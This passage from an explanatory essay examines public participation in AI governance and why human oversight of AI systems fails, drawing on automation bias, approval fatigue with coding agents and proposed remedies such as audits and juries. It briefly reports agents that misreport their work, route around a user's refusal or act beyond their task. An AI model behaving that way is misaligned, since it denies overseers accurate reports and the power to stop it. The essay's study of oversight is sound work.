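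More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI would do better than a professional mediator. Participants also never talked to one another directly. People who agree on a carefully worded statement may still disagree about what to do.

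Software had a smaller role in Taiwan's assembly. An automated platform managed speaking turns and encouraged quiet people to talk, while participants had to persuade one another. Participants rated the discussions 8.1 out of 10 for equal participation. But the assembly had no groups with human moderators for comparison, so the score doesn't show that the software made the discussions fairer.

OpenAI compared people with AI at turning participants' comments into proposed rules. A researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this inference. OpenAI points out that a researcher can't read the comments of millions of people. One example is also not enough to show which method is better overall.

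A person or machine that summarises a discussion can change its result by leaving something out. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could criticise the summary and have it revised, but OpenAI's participants had no such chance to correct the proposed rules.

### Other decisions the public could make

A constitution comes late in the making of a model, after the developer has chosen the data and the goal. Bachmann and colleagues identify collective choices much earlier, starting with whether anyone should build the system at all. The housing cooperative with the AI system for repairs shows what its members could decide at each stage:

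| Stage | A question for the tenants |
|---|---|
| Permission | Should software rank repairs at all? |
| Data | Should it learn from old records, which may reflect years of neglect in one building? |
| Labels | Who decides which past repairs were urgent? |
| Design | Would they accept a less accurate system that can explain its rankings? |
| Goal | Should it favour quick jobs or tenants' health? |
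| Launch | How many mistakes are too many? |
| Daily use | What information may it use, and which rules apply when two conflict? |

Different questions suit different voting rules. Suppose five tenants say they would accept at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 50 serious mistakes a year. The average is 12.2, far above what four of them would accept, because of one extreme answer. The median is 3, and would still be 3 if the last tenant said 500. Bachmann and colleagues recommend medians for such limits because they give people less reason to exaggerate.

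They also suggest checking whether public input helped. A developer could compare the system's answers with and without people's stated preferences. If most people preferred the answers that ignored those preferences, something would have gone wrong in combining their views. This check would be a useful addition to the 2023 trial, which compared two constitutions but never asked participants which model they preferred.

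Tenants can't be expected to judge every technical choice, and a supplier can always claim that the option the tenants want won't work. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that expert organisations could represent the public on such questions. Tenants would then need a way to replace representatives who served them badly.

### How much power participants had

The Democracy Levels framework ranks arrangements by how much power they give people. Bachmann and colleagues describe its scale as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. The cases so far are near the consultation end.

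| Case | Who set the agenda | Who decided what to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 trial | Participants wrote most statements, and researchers filtered them | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI chose the prompts | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | Organisers chose four topics, and participants chose questions for the experts | The government and legislature |

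Anthropic's trial is slightly closer to collective control than OpenAI's survey, because participants could raise their own topics and the researchers trained a model on the result. Taiwan's participants had no more formal power than Anthropic's, but they advised politicians whom voters can remove. Debian is much closer to collective control, because its developers can vote to rewrite its constitution.

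Critics object to the organisers' control over the agenda. People answering a survey about how a chatbot should discuss politics have no chance to say that the company shouldn't build a stronger one. Huang and colleagues reply that their 21 opening examples, seven of which came directly from Anthropic's constitution, probably made little difference among 275 statements. That answers the worry about the examples, but the researchers still chose the subject, which was a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI accepts that its choice of prompts shaped the answers.

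Organisers can also ignore the result. OpenAI defends its internal review by pointing out that participants judged single answers and couldn't see wider risks, such as someone using a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to adopt every popular proposal, but the company could explain the risk to participants and ask them again. That would show whether they had overlooked the risk or were willing to accept it.

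A third complaint is that organisers consult people once and then move on. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that most public involvement in AI comes after developers have made the main design decisions. Some researchers call superficial involvement "participation washing". OpenAI describes its survey as a first step, and it invited the original participants back for the later study, though only to rank more answers. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has promised more assemblies, but in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI* it calls the participants' views "important references" for policy, which commits it to very little.

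Elmqvist and colleagues think communities can influence smaller systems built on a general model much more easily than the model itself. Local government offers similar opportunities. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A county can act on advice about its own software without an AI company's consent, and residents can see whether it follows that advice.

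### An assembly for the most powerful models

Others want assemblies to take on much larger decisions. The Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

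Landemore and Tang compare the race between laboratories to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them for days, only if they all stay at their posts, and each stays only as long as they trust the others not to leave to chase a hare. Laboratories and governments, they argue, would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a risky lead but fear that their rivals will cheat. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators into their systems, but Landemore and Tang respond that evaluators the companies bring in, using the companies' own risk limits, can't reassure a rival government. They want a witness that all sides find credible.

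This could work if the racers prefer to slow down together. A company or government that expected to win outright, and thought the risk worth taking, would keep racing even if it trusted everyone else. An assembly could condemn that choice, but someone with power over the company or government would have to stop it.

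## Why people who are in charge stop deciding, and what might help

An assembly that can stop an AI system would still have to notice when it should. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can refuse any command it asks to run, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Researchers can test whether people are paying attention by planting a mistake and seeing who notices.

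### Too many decisions

Anthropic tested whether people overseeing a coding agent would refuse a dangerous command. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while the agent asked for permission to run commands, and at one point a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

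Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing human approval with the checker, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't explain why the testers did worse later on.

Many programmers get tired of approval requests and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or poorly informed human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

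In August 2026 Anthropic made the checker the default for individual and team subscribers. This probably prevents accidents, but it also means a person no longer makes most of these decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant permission requests and an AI reviewer they can barely control. Claude Code's users do have some control, since they can list actions the checker must never allow.

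### Too little time

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, points out that the people who oversee algorithms have many cases to review and a tight schedule (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025).

AI agents add to what supervisors have to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that someone supervising an agent may have to follow its plan, reasoning, choice of tools and messages to other agents, all of which appear faster than anyone can review them. Reading only the agent's summary is risky, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

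More time doesn't always solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases, more than 12 minutes each. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half were given ordinary advice from ChatGPT, and the other half were given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups were free to ignore the advice. The physicians given ordinary advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

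### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

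| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers can also be misled when an AI system flags nothing. In a smaller British study, ten professional readers of breast scans looked for cancers that an AI system had missed. They found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers when they worked alone, but 39 per cent when they worked with the system.

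Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would see, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Results from more realistic settings are weaker. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four, and the three of the nine with the weakest evidence of bias, tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which physicians who received an AI assessment wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who didn't.

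People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and members of the public did this more often than they followed wrong advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed difficult written cases. GPT-4, by now an old model, scored 92 per cent on its own. The physicians who could use it scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74, a difference that could easily be chance.

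A human reviewer therefore helps only if she can tell good advice from bad, and she may not be able to. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

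The best-known medical evidence comes from Poland. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The share of their colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the change to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

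Reducing human work doesn't always reduce quality. A Swedish trial of breast screening assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two radiologists or to a system in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read each scan. The AI system cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial tested radiologists and AI working together, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would manage if the AI failed.

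### No power to refuse

A reviewer who notices a mistake may still let it through if she would be penalised for rejecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding a system must not harm people's careers, as it can when their employer judges them by how many cases they finish. If the housing cooperative paid its caretaker a bonus for sending out all 90 repair orders by nine o'clock, he would have a good reason not to question any of them.

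Agents can also work around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software developer recalls that when she turned down several requests, the agent tried another route. Trying another route is useful if she objected to a particular command, but not if she objected to what the agent was trying to do.

Child protection offers the best example of people using an algorithm without giving up their own judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care, which they were free to ignore. Children in the families whose scores were shown later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families,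 although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups.

The teams considered more than the score when deciding which families to investigate. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, though they couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide would have been illegal and impractical. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, discussed each case together and could refuse its advice. The caretaker with his list of 90 jobs also has information of his own, but he can discuss the jobs with others and refuse advice only if the cooperative makes that possible.

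### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on how governments should oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then make it easier to adopt a faulty system, because an agency can point to the person who checks it. If something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the supplier.

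Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting. The teams in the child protection trial used the score well, so his pessimism about reviewers doesn't hold everywhere. But nobody could have known that they would until somebody tested it, which supports his demand for evidence.

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

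- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

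None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The powers to override and stop a system are worth having. Awareness of automation bias looks like weaker protection, since a 20-hour course didn't stop the physicians in Pakistan from following bad advice. Article 14 also sets no limit on how many cases one person reviews in an hour, so a supplier could meet every requirement and still sell the system to an employer who allows forty seconds for each case.

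### Rivals who skip the review

Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated checker complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Faster teams may have been more likely to adopt it. But if the checker caused the whole difference, a company that kept approving each command by hand would complete about a fifth fewer changes than rivals that used it. Its managers would be in the same position as the insurers whose competitor dismissed its claims checkers.

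The same pressure affects individuals. A programmer who reads every command will look slow next to a colleague who doesn't. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission requests switched off.

### An attention budget

People can't review every decision an AI system makes, so a group has to choose which ones to look at. An energy cooperative with 1,000 members, for example, might have an AI system that makes 50,000 decisions a week about when to charge members' home batteries, how much to bill each member and whose supply to reduce when power is short.

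Suppose each of 1,000 members gives ten minutes a week, or 10,000 minutes in total. If three people spend five minutes each on a decision, checking it takes 15 minutes. The members can then check about 667 of the week's 50,000 decisions, or 1.3 per cent. To check them all, each member would have to give twelve and a half hours a week.

The random sample of 667 cases will probably include common mistakes but miss rare ones. If the system makes the same billing mistake in 1 per cent of its decisions, the sample will contain about seven examples. The chance that it contains none is 0.99^667, or about 0.1 per cent. But if the system makes one disastrous decision, such as cutting off a member who depends on a ventilator at home, the sample has a 98.7 per cent chance of missing it.

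### Random audits

A random audit is good at catching recurring faults. A fault that affects only five decisions a week has a 97 per cent chance of turning up in the sample within a year.

Doctors who see one alarm at a time cannot work out how often a warning program is wrong, so somebody has to look at many cases together. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alarms were false.

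But an audit's success depends on how often its reviewers notice mistakes. If each of the cooperative's reviewers noticed a mistake as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, and one objection was enough to flag a case, the chance of catching the billing fault in a given week would fall from 99.9 to 91 per cent. If two of the three reviewers had to object, the chance would be only 29 per cent. The cooperative should therefore let any reviewer flag a case for a closer look. It could also plant a few known mistakes in the sample to measure how many its reviewers catch.

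*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, to find out which reviewers approve without reading. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This makes automation bias less likely, but it takes reviewers more time, so they can check fewer cases.

### Juries chosen by lot

Ten minutes a week is too short to learn much. The cooperative could instead draw 20 members by lot each week and ask each for 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. In 50 weeks everyone would serve once, and the total time would be the same.

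If the jurors still spent five minutes on each case, each would decide 100 in a day and probably stop paying attention, as Anthropic's testers did. If they instead formed four panels of five and spent 50 minutes on each case, they would decide 40 cases a week, and a sample that small has only a 33 per cent chance of containing the billing fault. Juries are therefore better suited to difficult cases and to setting rules, such as whether illness should protect a member from having her supply reduced.

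The child protection trial gives some support for deciding in groups, since the algorithm improved fairness more in larger teams. But the social workers in the trial were professionals, while people chosen by lot would have to rely on experts to explain the system. Whoever picks the experts and the cases would have a lot of influence over the verdict. The advantage of a lottery is that nobody can fill the jury with allies or know in advance whom to bribe.

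### Approval only for costly or irreversible steps

People seem to pay more attention when an AI system asks them about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command, but 39 per cent of the plans it submits before starting work. Plans give people more to disagree with, so greater attention explains only part of the difference.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the main agent platforms are moving towards requiring different levels of approval for different actions. The energy cooperative could let its system charge batteries freely but require people to approve every cut in supply. If the system proposed 500 cuts a week, checking them all would take 7,500 minutes. Three people would then certainly see the ventilator case. The remaining 2,500 minutes would be enough to check a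 random sample of 166 other decisions, which would still have an 81 per cent chance of including the billing fault.

Somebody has to decide in advance which steps matter, which is hard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote their own rules for an agent. Only 26 of their 140 rules made a decision, while the other 114 told the agent to ask again later. The agent then took 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of which the users had approved when asked. Their rules gave less protection than asking users at the time.

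Small actions can also add up to a large effect. A system that never cut anyone off but overcharged every member by a few pence would stay below any sensible threshold, so the cooperative would still need random audits.

Reviewers may do better if something warns them which cases to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was in general, and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. However, all the models may make the same mistake, and a green light would then make the bad advice more convincing.

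### Delays before action

A delay lets the people a decision affects do some of the checking. If the cooperative sent a warning two days before reducing anyone's supply, the member with the ventilator would almost certainly object, and she knows something about her case that reviewers couldn't see in the data. Hearing appeals against 1 per cent of all decisions would take 7,500 of the 10,000 minutes, and hearing appeals against 2 per cent would take more time than the cooperative has.

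The case for delays is based more on reasoning than on measurement. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate friction at important moments, because people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful thought in the middle of a task. A delay doesn't help if nobody is paying attention, which is a real danger in organisations where few members vote, such as most DAOs. It can also do harm. A two-day wait is reasonable before a planned cut in the electricity supply, but not when the grid is about to fail.

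### AI delegates

Members could also let AI agents take part for them. Pournaras and colleagues describe research on using AI to vote as a person's proxy, or to find someone with similar views who could vote for them. In the energy cooperative, a member's agent might agree to give up her battery on Tuesday evening in return for cheaper power at the weekend. It could make thousands of these agreements a year without using any of her ten minutes.

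The worst result of a small trade is a slightly higher bill. A vote on the cooperative's rules is different, because the member may not have formed an opinion until somebody asks her. Preferences are also hard to predict, as OpenAI found when it tested the criteria from its public survey on individual participants. If all 1,000 delegates ran on the same model, they could all make the same mistakes.

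There is little evidence yet of how such agents would behave in a real community. *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop in Thailand where 15 people imagined an AI steward for every shared resource, from a family to the Internet Archive. In their scenarios, stewards bargained with each other over the same person's time, and a spouse hired an agent to deceive the marriage's steward. Hu concludes that the stewards would become another commons that somebody would have to govern. Members with ten minutes a week would then have to use some of that time to check their own agents.

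A more limited delegate could read all the proposals, pick out the three its owner was most likely to care about, and leave the voting to her. She could still miss an important proposal, but she would decide on the ones she saw.

### AI systems that predict a human panel

Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, has suggested a way to make a small amount of human judgement go further. It would work roughly like this in the energy cooperative:

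1. Anyone may enter an AI system, and each system gives its answer to all 50,000 decisions.
2. A human panel studies a random sample of the decisions carefully, without seeing those answers.
3. The cooperative scores each system by how closely it matched the panel.
4. The best system, or a combination of the best ones, makes the remaining decisions.

The cases the panel will study aren't revealed in advance, so the systems have to do well on every case. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If one system agrees with the panel 90 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, and their errors are independent, 667 cases are enough to rank them correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Buterin has backed an experiment called Deep Funding that uses this approach to divide money among open-source projects. Jurors compare some of the projects, and AI models compete to extend those judgements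 to the rest.

The winning system learns to imitate the panel, including its prejudices and mistakes, much as AI writers on Community Notes learn to please raters. The score is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A system could match the panel on 666 ordinary cases and still cut off the ventilator, so the cooperative would need human approval for cuts in supply as well.

### Which remedies need shared control

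Any firm could start using most of these remedies right away, but it can't guarantee on its own that the people doing the checking can overrule the firm.

| Remedy | What a firm could do alone | What needs a commons or decentralised control |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Check a sample and publish the results | Auditors who draw the sample themselves and whom the owner can't dismiss |
| Juries chosen by lot | Ask a jury for advice | Verdicts that the owner has to follow |
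| Approval thresholds | Make staff approve irreversible steps | Members who decide which steps those are |
| Delays | Wait two days and hear complaints | Members who can extend the wait or cancel the action |
| AI delegates | Offer customers an agent that negotiates for them | Votes for the delegates to cast, and agents that answer only to their owners |
| Predicting a human panel | Choose its models with a panel of employees | An open contest, with a panel that the owner doesn't select |

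Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI developers have so far made little use of decentralised governance, so there is much more evidence for the middle column than for the last. The Swedish radiologists and the American social workers improved their results without owning or governing the systems they used.

A firm that sets up human review can also abolish it, but members of a cooperative can at least vote to keep it. Competition would still push them to drop it unless every rival had to keep it too. Article 14 of the EU AI Act could impose that requirement on suppliers of high-risk systems in the EU, if regulators test whether the oversight works and not only whether a stop button exists.
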